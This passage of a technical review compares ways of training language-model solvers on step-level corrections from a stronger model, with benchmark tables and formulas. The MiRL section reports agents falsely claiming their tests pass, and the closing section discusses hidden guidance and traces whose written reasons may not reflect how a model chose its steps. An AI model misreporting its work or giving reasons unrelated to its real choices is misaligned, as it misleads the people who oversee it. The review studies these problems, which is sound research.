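$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If fine-tuning then favours the unlikely token, the model may give each of them 0.5 partway through, which raises the entropy to 0.69. When this happens at thousands of positions, the model writes more randomly, and its attempts are a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Longer fine-tuning would eventually make the model confident again, but by then it may have memorised the solutions and lost some of its own way of reasoning.

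In the experiments, fine-tuning on text from other writers raised entropy, while InT left it close to the original level. Ranking the methods by likelihood gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass@k. Yang and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. The methods differ in other ways, since a reference solution is usually a short summary that leaves out the exploration and checking in a reasoning trace.

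### Results after reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues compared InT with four other ways to train the same solver. All of them included 400 steps of GRPO. The scores on IMO-AnswerBench and on the November 2025 contest of HMMT, a student competition, are average accuracies, while those on AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist are pass@8:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean of the four | Training problems |
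|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions first | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions first | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
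| InT first | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% | 28.8% |

InT had the best score on three of the four benchmarks. On AMO-Bench, fine-tuning on rewritten solutions did slightly better.

The published averages include the score on the training problems, which makes InT's lead over plain reinforcement learning look larger than it is on new problems. With that score, InT averages 33.7% and plain reinforcement learning 28.3%. On the four benchmarks alone, the lead falls from 5.5 points to 3.0.

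The main result is a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but plain reinforcement learning accounts for almost 12 of them. The remaining 2.2 points are less than one problem, because the test used only 40 hand-picked problems from the benchmark. The benchmark's other problems were among the sources of training data. Training on them doesn't explain the lead over plain reinforcement learning, but it makes the comparison with outside models less fair. Yang and colleagues report that their solver beat gpt-oss-20b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, by 25.6% to 23.4%.

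The gain on Apex Shortlist is larger, at 5.5 points over plain reinforcement learning. The table gives one figure for each method and does not show how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

Fine-tuning the solver on reference solutions and then applying reinforcement learning made it perform worse on all four benchmarks than it did with no training, although it improved on the training problems. The same solutions were useful when they served only to correct the solver's traces.

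These are small open models, far weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. The experiments show how much InT can improve a model that fails most Olympiad problems, but not whether it would help one that already solves them.

### A smaller solver corrected by Gemini

Yang and colleagues had previously trained e3-1.7B on replacements written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 64 problems that the solver had failed in 32 attempts, first for fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning.

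Reinforcement learning on the same 64 problems did not improve the original solver because it hardly ever solved them. Fine-tuning the solver on Gemini's full solutions improved its performance on those problems but made it worse on others. Both comparison models were therefore trained on 1,216 problems, including many easier ones.

InT still did better on new problems of the same kind, with a pass@8 of 23.6%, compared with 15.9% for plain reinforcement learning and 14.8% after fine-tuning on full solutions. Its average accuracy on seven competition benchmarks was 29.7%, about two points higher than either. Most of that advantage over plain reinforcement learning came from one competition, BRUMO, where InT scored 53.8% and plain reinforcement learning scored 46.3%. Plain reinforcement learning did better than InT on CMIMC and equally well on AIME.

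This makes it less likely that InT's results depend on one particular solver or corrector. It also suggests that a few dozen good corrections can replace a much larger set of problems, although the training sets compared differed in both size and difficulty.

### Whether the solver memorised the corrections

Yang and colleagues argue that memorising 1,076 corrections does not explain the solver's improvement on its training problems. They give two examples from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, neither of which was in the training set.

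In the first example, the original model and the InT model both started from a wrong formula. The InT model worked out the case $n = 3$, got 3, and then questioned its formula and replaced it with the correct one, $\binom{n}{2}$. In the second, the task was to decide which whole numbers are "cool" under a rule in the problem. Both models concluded that any cool number that is even must be a multiple of four. Only the InT model then considered that 12 might not be cool, which led it to the right hypothesis.

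The model can't have memorised either correction, but two selected examples don't show how often this happens. The comparison is also with the untrained model, so plain reinforcement learning might have taught the same habit. In both examples, the InT model wrote the wrong claim and then disputed it, which is curious because its training examples contained replacements instead of the errors. Perhaps some of the replacements taught it to test small cases, which helps both to avoid mistakes and to notice them. The benchmark results and the higher probability of replacements on test problems are stronger evidence against memorisation.

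### Training with hints

Some methods give the solver part of the reference solution as a hint during reinforcement learning, instead of using the solution to write training text. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) does this with the same 4-billion-parameter solver and shares two authors with InT.

For each hard problem, the researchers look for the shortest opening of the reference solution that lets the solver succeed at least once. If none works, they use a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. During training, half of the hard problems come with this hint and an instruction to continue from it, and half come without. They train the solver only on the text it generates, not on the hint.

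Qu and colleagues argue that this helps even when the hint is gone because hinted attempts teach the solver how to finish from a promising position. Without the hint, the solver then only has to reach a similar position, not reproduce the exact words of the reference solution. Reasoning models make this easier because they often restate and re-examine earlier steps, so a hinted attempt also contains reasoning close to what the solver would write without a hint.

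They tested this by telling the solver not to repeat or paraphrase the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as the explanation predicts. The learning seems to transfer to problems without hints because the solver finds its own route back to the start of the problem.

Results on the hard training problems, all without hints at test time, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
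|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| The same, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on full reference solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on hints and the solver's successful continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% |

Pass@16 rose more than accuracy did, so hints mainly helped the solver with problems it had almost never solved. On the 2025 HMMT competition, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 37.8%.

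Hints also protected accuracy on hard problems when Qu and colleagues added about a thousand easy ones to the training set. Without hints, accuracy on the hard problems fell from 13.6% to 2.2%, because the solver kept improving on problems it could already solve. With hints, it was 14.0%.

The poor results of fine-tuning on reference solutions agree with those of Yang and colleagues, but the results for hints do not. In the InT comparison, reinforcement learning with hints averaged two points lower than plain reinforcement learning on the four benchmarks. Yang and colleagues trained the hint baseline on the hint dataset from Qu's group instead of their own problems, so the difference could come from the problems rather than the hints. The comparison between hints and replacement steps is weak for the same reason.

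InT first teaches the solver to write the step that leads to a promising position, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the rest of the solution. Training with hints reverses this order, so the solver practises continuing from a promising position before it learns to reach one itself. Combining the methods might work better than using either alone, since even before training the solver got more problems right with both a hint and a replacement than with either alone.

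### Correcting attempts during reinforcement learning

InT generates its corrections once, from the original solver's mistakes. After a few hundred updates, the solver may be making different mistakes. MInTRL (Chen and colleagues, September 2026) corrects the solver while it is writing and produces new corrections throughout training.

For each problem, the solver makes eight ordinary attempts and eight in which the corrector reviews the solver's work chunk by chunk and makes short replacements. Each of the 16 attempts receives a reward based on its final answer and becomes training data.

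GRPO assumes that the solver wrote the text it learns from. When a corrector wrote part of it, the usual remedy is an importance weight, which is the solver's probability for that part divided by the corrector's. These weights quickly become extreme. If the solver gives each of 64 tokens a probability of 10% and the corrector gives each 90%, the weight for the whole correction is about $10^{-61}$, and the attempt no longer affects training.

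Chen and colleagues avoid the weights by treating the update as a regression. They start from a common aim in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current solver $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The best possible solver $\pi^*$ for this aim has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r - V)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for attempt $y$, and $V$ is a constant for each problem that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives a target for how much the probability of each attempt should change. The loss is the squared distance from that target, with the average reward $\bar{r}$ of the eight ordinary attempts in place of $V$:

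$$\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - (r - \bar{r})\right)^2$$

The target doesn't depend on who wrote the attempt, so computing the loss doesn't require the corrector's probabilities. Suppose two of the eight ordinary attempts at the shirt problem succeed. A corrected attempt then has a target of +0.75 if it reaches 33 dollars and −0.25 if it fails. At the start of an update, the loss raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its target, much as GRPO does with advantages.

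This loss has difficulty with corrections that the solver finds very unlikely, because it measures every change relative to the solver's old probabilities. In a second version, Chen and colleagues replace the old log-probability of each corrector token with a constant, −0.2 in mathematics and −0.1 in programming. These constants correspond to probabilities of 82% and 90%, so the loss treats the correction as text the solver should already find likely.

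The formula implies that the constant also pushes the solver somewhat toward imitating unfamiliar corrections, whether or not they lead to the right answer. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.001$, a 64-token correction in mathematics has the same effect as adding about 0.13 to the attempt's reward if the solver gives each token a probability of 10%.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as solvers, with thinking switched off, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the corrector. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and three programming benchmarks. MENTOR is an earlier method that mixes a stronger model's choices into the solver's attempts:

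| Training | 1.7B, mathematics | 1.7B, programming | 4B, mathematics | 4B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 40.4% | 14.8% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | 17.7% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the corrector's full solutions, then GRPO | 25.2% | 59.9% | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| MENTOR | 26.0% | 50.8% | 55.4% | 71.8% |
| MInTRL, solver's old probabilities | 29.6% | 55.6% | 51.2% | 71.9% |
| MInTRL, constant | 35.5% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 72.6% |

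The smaller solver benefited most, reaching twice the mathematics accuracy it had with GRPO. For the larger solver, the version with the constant scored only 0.4 points higher than MENTOR in mathematics, and the version without it scored lower than GRPO. But MInTRL took only 29% to 40% as long as MENTOR while corrections were switched on.

The corrector's accuracy in mathematics was 43.1%, lower than the 4-billion-parameter solver reached with GRPO alone. A corrector this weak can do little to improve the solver towards the end of training. Chen and colleagues use it only for the first 200 of 500 updates, then continue with ordinary GRPO. The advantage of corrected attempts over ordinary ones shrank almost to nothing during training, which suggests that the solver had learned much of what it could from the corrector.

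Some corrections did harm. In one example, the solver fixed its own sign error and correctly found that a derivative was −1. The corrector replaced this with a step that had the wrong sign, and the solver then answered 1. The reward depends on the final answer, so a failure like this usually counts against the attempt instead of teaching the solver to copy the correction.

MInTRL also changed how the solver writes. The shares of its programming solutions that used "wait", "actually" and "maybe" in the first 512 words were each 55 to 84 percentage points higher than after GRPO. Although the method removes errors, the trained solver seems to reconsider its work more. This may be because some of the printed corrections prompt the solver to question what it has just done.

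Replacing the corrector with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is better at both kinds of task, did not give consistently better results. With the constant, the smaller solver's programming score fell from 62.0% to 53.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that this model's text is less familiar to the solver, though they also kept the settings they had chosen for the original corrector.

In the self-correcting variant, the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 corrects the copy being trained. The corrector receives a short private plan of the solution and an instruction not to reveal it. The version with the solver's old probabilities did better here than the version with the constant, the reverse of the main mathematics results. This is probably because a model already gives a reasonable probability to its own corrections, so the constant isn't needed. Both versions beat GRPO. They also beat a method that averaged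 45.0%, in which the solver imitates the probabilities of a copy that has seen the plan.

### Agents that work in a terminal

Corrections are harder to reuse when the agent acts on a computer. The text of a failed attempt is easy to cut, but cutting it doesn't undo actions the agent may already have taken, such as deleting a file or installing a program. Many mistakes are also specific to one task, so correcting them would teach the agent little about others.

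Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, address both problems for agents that complete tasks by typing commands. Their method, published in October 2026, uses corrections to find out which mistakes matter and then trains the agent without them:

1. The agent attempts 2,017 tasks twice each. A larger model checks every step and replaces the bad ones, so that the attempt can continue and reveal later mistakes.
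2. Another model sorts the 12,746 bad steps into types. Eight types account for 52.1% of them, including false claims about tests and retrying a failed command without fixing the cause.
3. For each type, the researchers take 80 prefixes that end just before such a mistake. They rerun the commands in a fresh copy of the task and keep the prefix only if every output is identical. Of 640 prefixes, 219 passed.
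4. The agent continues from these prefixes and receives a reward only if the finished task passes its tests and another model judges that the next five steps avoid the mistake.

The agent never trains on the larger model's corrections. The resets of Samanta and colleagues are similar in this respect, since they also cut before an error and let the solver continue on its own. The second condition on the reward is new. Without it, an agent that claimed success without checking would still be rewarded whenever its work happened to pass the tests, which would reinforce such claims.

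Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and added the parts of the method one at a time. The first benchmark is Terminal-Bench Lite, with 100 tasks, and the second is the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89:

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 189 random tasks, from the beginning | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| 189 tasks with the common mistakes, from the beginning | 37.4% | 16.5% |
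| The same tasks, from just before the mistakes | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| The same, with a reward for avoiding the mistake | 51.8% | 21.3% |

Choosing tasks on which the agent often went wrong made training worse, because more groups contained no success. Starting just before the mistake more than offset this loss, and the stricter reward added a further gain of about the same size. The resulting agent outscored TMax-4B, which was trained from the same model on a pool of 14,600 tasks and scored 47.4% and 20.6%. MiRL needed 35% as many rollouts.

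The Terminal-Bench Lite scores are somewhat inflated for all these agents, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which saved version of each model to report. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, MiRL scored 21.1% and TMax-4B scored 20.2% over 16 further evaluations, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty. Each method had only one training run.

When the MiRL agent continued from prefixes it had not trained on, its false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% of samples according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a different model. TMax-4B, which trained only on whether the tests passed, made such claims in 22.5% and 28.4% of samples, according to the same two judges. It was also about five times as likely as the original model to print a binary file as text, while the MiRL agent did so about as rarely as the original.

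## Over-steering: when the correction does too much

A replacement step should redirect a failed attempt and leave the rest of the reasoning to the solver. It does too much if it reveals the answer, so that the solver copies instead of reasoning, or if it contains so much text the solver would never write that the solver learns little from it. It can also replace reasoning that was right, or leave the solver dependent on help it won't have later. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent the others, because even a three-word correction can reveal the answer, and a long one can be hard to learn from even if it doesn't.

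### Corrections that reveal the answer

Suppose the corrector of the shirt trace keeps steps 1 and 2 and adds this:

> The shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25% off before it adds tax. 25% is a quarter, so I need a quarter of 40. *With the discount and the tax, the total is 33 dollars.* The buyer pays 33 dollars.

The attempt now ends correctly, but the solver has calculated nothing. Fine-tuning on the corrected step makes "33 dollars" more likely in this one problem and doesn't help with a shirt that costs 60 dollars. It may even teach the solver to state totals without working them out. Reinforcement learning from final answers gives copying 33 the same reward as calculating it.

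Yang and colleagues discard corrections that contain the final answer, and their corrector also checks its own drafts for it. A search for "33" would catch the step above, but not this one:

> *The price after the discount is 30 dollars, and the tax is 3 dollars.*

The model only has to add 30 and 3. The formula $k+1$ in the correction to the sequence problem was the same kind of leak.

Keeping only corrections whose continuations succeed can make such leaks more common in the training data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 corrections give the answer away, and almost all of these lead to success, while only a quarter of the other 950 do. The filter then leaves about 50 leaks among about 288 examples, so their share rises from 5% to about 17%.

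The best evidence that leaks do harm comes from Rollout-Time Intervention, where the corrector is given information about how the task will be graded. In route planning, such a corrector could fill in the right coordinates without searching for them, which the solver can't do on a new task. When Chen and colleagues removed the verifier that rejects such corrections, the solver became much less consistent. It completed only 7.3% of the route-planning tasks in all four attempts, compared with 24.7% after plain GRPO and 39.3% with the verifier. It completed 38.0% of tasks at least once in four attempts, a smaller drop from the 43.3% after plain GRPO. The verifier also rejects invented tool results and wrong settings, so leaks may account for only part of the damage.

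Checking that a step follows from the visible text works better for these tasks than for mathematics. Nobody can deduce a customer's name from a conversation that never mentions it. But every correct statement about a mathematics problem follows from the problem, including the answer, so the verifier would have to judge whether the solver could plausibly have taken the step at that point, which is much harder. In Rollout-Time Intervention, the verifier and the corrector are also the same model, so the verifier may miss the same things as the corrector.

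Neither safeguard catches a decisive idea that the solver could not realistically have found. The Fibonacci word is not the answer to the sequence problem, and mentioning it breaks no rule. But if the solver would think of it only once in a million attempts, the corrector has supplied the hard part of the solution. That is fine for finding out whether the attempt could be saved, but in training, the solver may learn to mention the Fibonacci word in similar problems without learning how to arrive at it.

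Yang and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens. Their corrector rescued many more problems when it had the reference solution, but some of its steps may have corrected a slip while others supplied the main idea. Sampling many of the solver's next steps from the same prefix would help distinguish these cases, because a solver that sometimes writes an equivalent step could have found the idea without the corrector.

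### How much of the corrector's text is too much

A correction that reveals nothing can still be hard to learn from if it differs too much from the solver's own writing. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other writers' text made the solver's choices more random. MInTRL, which corrects the solver while it writes, directly tests how much outside text is useful.

Chen and colleagues varied how many times the corrector could review an attempt and how long each correction could be, which changed the share of tokens the corrector wrote. They compared each setting with the same training without corrections. In both versions of MInTRL, the gain was largest when the corrector wrote about 2% to 4% of the tokens. Beyond that the gain shrank, and with the most correction the solver did worse than with none.

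The main experiments limit correction to 256 tokens per attempt, which is 4% of a 6,400-token attempt and 2% of a 12,800-token attempt.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to text too far from what the solver would write. Wrong corrections are another possible cause, since a corrector that intervenes more often also makes more mistakes. The number of reviews also affects where corrections can occur, because with 512 tokens between reviews, four reviews cover only about the first 2,000 tokens of the solver's work. The best share could therefore differ with a more reliable corrector or corrections in other places.

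Rollout-Time Intervention corrects far more heavily within an attempt. During training on the phone-company tasks, its corrector successfully replaced a third of the steps under review (5,166 of 15,440), and the solver still improved a great deal. But only 15% of groups needed correction, and each of those included only one corrected attempt out of eight, so corrected attempts made up about 2% of the training data. Perhaps a solver can learn from a heavily corrected attempt as long as it produced most of the other attempts itself.

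The perplexity limit in Rollout-Time Intervention also reduces the amount of unfamiliar text. With no limit, training improved steadily but levelled off at a lower success rate. A limit of 20 gave the most erratic progress. Like a limit on length, a perplexity limit doesn't stop leaks, because a leak such as "33" is short and adds little to the average over a whole step.

### A theorem about sparse corrections

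Chen and colleagues support MInTRL with a theorem about how many corrections a solver can still learn from. They assume that sampling reveals a correct attempt only if its probability is above a threshold $\epsilon_{\text{sample}}$. The solver can learn from an attempt if its probability is above a lower threshold, $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. Corrections are useful for attempts whose probability is between the two thresholds, which the solver is unlikely to find but can learn from.

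They also assume that the solver always gives the best next token a probability of at least $\nu$. Now suppose a corrector writes the best token at up to $N$ positions and the solver writes everything else. At the corrected positions, the corrector writes the token with certainty, whereas the solver would have written it with a probability of at least $\nu$. All other tokens have the same probability as before. If a correct attempt has a probability above $\epsilon_{\text{sample}}$ with the corrector's help, its probability without help is therefore

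$$\pi(y \mid x) > \epsilon_{\text{sample}}\,\nu^N$$

The solver is guaranteed to be able to learn from the attempt as long as $\epsilon_{\text{sample}}\,\nu^N \ge \epsilon_{\text{train}}$.

If the sampling threshold is $10^{-3}$, the training threshold is $10^{-9}$ and the minimum token probability is 0.01, three corrections are allowed, because $10^{-3} \times 0.01^3 = 10^{-9}$. A fourth would lower the bound to $10^{-11}$, below the training threshold. The solver might still learn from an attempt with four corrections if it gave some of those tokens a probability well above 1%, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

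The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. It treats each correction as a single token, while a correction in MInTRL can be 64 tokens long. Even if the solver gave each of those tokens a 50% chance, one correction would reduce the probability of the attempt by a factor of about $10^{19}$, while the limit in the example is $10^6$. The theorem also assumes that the corrector always writes the best token, which a real corrector doesn't. The minimum probability of 1% rules out the hardest cases, because a single token with a one-in-a-million chance would use up the limit for all three corrections.

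The thresholds are hard to take literally too. An attempt of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of about $10^{-46}$. Almost no long attempt would pass a threshold of $10^{-3}$, yet solvers often find correct solutions because there are so many ways to write them. The theorem also doesn't imply that heavy intervention will do worse than none, since a solver that can't learn from its corrected attempts might gain nothing from them. It explains why there could be a trade-off, but the figure of 2% to 4% comes entirely from the experiment.

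### Stronger correctors and when to stop

A better corrector might allow more intervention. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 51.3% on the mathematics benchmarks and 73.7% on the programming ones, compared with 43.1% and 63.2% for the usual corrector, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The table shows the solver's average score after training with each corrector, using two versions of the loss, one with the solver's old probabilities and one with the constant.

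| Solver and subject | Old probabilities, usual corrector | Old probabilities, stronger corrector | Constant, usual corrector | Constant, stronger corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 29.6% | 36.8% | 35.5% | 34.8% |
| 1.7B, programming | 55.6% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 53.0% |
| 4B, mathematics | 51.2% | 52.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| 4B, programming | 71.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 66.5% |

The stronger corrector helped in three of the four comparisons when the loss used the old probabilities, but did worse in all four when it used the constant. Its corrections may be less familiar to the solver, and the constant pushes the solver to imitate unfamiliar corrections. Part of the over-steering may therefore come from the loss rather than from the stronger corrector.

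Chen and colleagues switch the corrector off after the first 200 updates. Early in training, even an unreliable corrector can lead the solver to successes it would rarely reach alone. Later the solver gains less from the corrector, while wrong and unnecessary corrections keep entering the training data. The reasoning is sensible, but they set the stopping point in advance and report no comparison with leaving the corrector on, so it isn't clear how much stopping helps.

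### Corrections that break right answers

InT corrects only attempts that are known to have failed, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In deployment, it is usually not known which attempts are wrong. MInTRL has the same problem during training because its corrector reviews an attempt before the solver has finished it. In one published example, the corrector replaced a correct derivative with a wrong one.

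In *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, Xia (2026) counts the answers that repairs fix and the answers they break. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and got 58 wrong. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then tried to improve the results by writing complete solutions instead of single steps. Replacing single steps poses the same risk to correct answers.

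| What the stronger model did | Wrong answers fixed, of 58 | Right answers broken, of 1,261 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 95.60% |
| Solved every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Solved only the flagged problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Solved flagged problems up to three times, with checks | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| Repaired flagged attempts up to three times, with checks | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

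Solving everything again lowered accuracy even though the second model was stronger. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic behind this. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $h$ the share of right answers it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ah$$

In Xia's test, solving every problem again fixed 22.4% of the wrong answers and broke only 3.7% of the right ones. But there were nearly 22 times as many right answers as wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 2.6 points. A corrector has to be more selective as the solver improves, because there are more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. On the Olympiad problems in InT, the solver was almost never right ($a$ was close to 0), so even a careless corrector could break few right answers.

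Guarded Repair keeps the original attempt unless it finds a good reason to replace it. Simple programs first look for signs of error, such as wrong arithmetic, a missing number or a quantity assigned to the wrong thing. They flagged 508 attempts, including 43 of the 58 wrong ones. The stronger model then wrote up to three repairs for each, and the system accepted the first that changed the answer and passed a set of checks. One check requires an equation in the repair to lead to its final answer. Without it, the system corrected 15 wrong answers and made 2 correct answers wrong.

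The zero in the last row of the table was partly luck. In three repeat runs, the system fixed 19, 13 and 12 wrong answers and broke 0, 1 and 2 right ones. In four samples of 1,000 easier arithmetic problems each, it fixed 87 to 104 answers and broke 0 to 6. Xia concludes that the checks reduce the risk but don't remove it.

The checks also reject good repairs. At least one repair was correct for 25 of the 58 wrong GSM8K answers, but the system rejected the correct repairs for 8 of those 25. In one of these problems, a dieter wants to lose 30 pounds in 200 days. A repair correctly multiplied 30 by 3,500 calories and divided by 200 to get 525 calories a day. The checks wrongly flagged a possible mix-up of the quantities, so the system kept the wrong answer, 31. On the first sample of the easier problems, the system rejected correct repairs for 38 of 130 wrong answers.

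Models that revise their own answers without new information show the same trade-off. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. More forceful instructions to change the answer caused more new errors than corrections.

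Some of these changes have nothing to do with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revision, but Jia and Mu measured 55.3% for the same model without revision, so many of the first answers in Zhang's test may have been unfinished or in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in content from changes in format and finds that format explains almost all of the difference between apparent gains and losses in small and medium-sized models.

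Other results are more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), revision generally improved accuracy. It turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases on one benchmark, but in up to 13.25% on two others, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. Recent models still differ widely. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decided whether to keep recommendations from a faulty simulator, then reviewed their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 decisions and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15.

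A gate that chooses which answers to revise can raise accuracy a lot or remove the gain from revising. In Zhang's test, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the records don't show that every gate was tested on separate data. UPTURN's gate also sends some correct attempts to be corrected, which does the most harm when nearly all the attempts are correct.

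Pointing a model to a suspected error doesn't help if the suspicion is wrong. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), giving GPT-3.5 its own guess about the location of an error reduced the share of errors it corrected from 26.8% to 15.5%, and doing the same with a Claude model reduced its share from 29.1% to 12.8%. These models are old, but Samanta and colleagues saw a similar but smaller drop when they gave Llama-3B its own comments on its errors.

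### Whether the solver comes to depend on help

A solver that always trains with help may learn only how to continue from that help. In the shirt example, it could become good at calculating the tax on 30 dollars without learning to find the discount. The clearest sign of this is in the POPE experiments, where a solver told not to repeat its hint did better with hints and worse without them.

The methods for training on corrections guard against this by leaving many attempts unaided. MInTRL leaves half of the attempts unaided even while the corrector is active. Rollout-Time Intervention corrects only groups in which every attempt fails, so corrections become rarer as the solver improves.

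The results suggest that these precautions work. Chen and colleagues recorded how often the solver succeeded in route planning before any correction. This rate rose during training and exceeded the rate under GRPO, so the solver was learning to complete tasks alone. The solver also came to assign higher probability to the corrections. That is weaker evidence, because the tasks that needed correction late in training differed from those at the start.

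### Whether a corrected trace still shows the solver's reasoning

People read traces partly to find out how a model reached its answer. A corrected trace is a less reliable guide to this, most obviously because somebody else wrote part of it. The better the corrector imitates the solver's voice, the harder this is for a reader to notice. Marking the inserted words in a stored copy would solve the problem for a single trace, but not for a solver trained on thousands of corrected traces.

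In MInTRL, a solver correcting itself sees a private plan of the solution, which it must use only as "silent guidance", without mentioning it. The corrector in Rollout-Time Intervention must likewise make its step look like a natural result of the visible conversation. In both cases, hidden information can determine the step, and the written reasons may only make it look plausible. A solver trained on such text could learn to give reasons that played no part in its choice. It could also learn to use those reasons to choose the step, because it must now find the step without the hidden information.

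The evidence so far is indirect. After training with MInTRL, solvers wrote "wait" and "maybe" far more often in their programming solutions. The share of solutions that used "compute", "use", "we can" or "we will" near the beginning was 25.5 to 33.8 percentage points lower than after GRPO, depending on the phrase. Chen and colleagues describe this as a more reflective pattern of visible reasoning. It could mean that the solver checks its work more, or that it has learned to imitate the corrector's style. Word counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations, since models trained with LEMMA and S²R disputed more of their steps without becoming more accurate.

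Traces can also be misleading without any such training. Phan and colleagues found that models sometimes gave right answers after reasoning that ended on wrong ones. To test whether corrections make this worse, one could plant the same errors in a solver's traces before and after training, and compare how often the solver changes its answer. If its answers depended less on the written reasoning after training, its traces would have become a poorer record of how it reasons. None of these studies makes that comparison.
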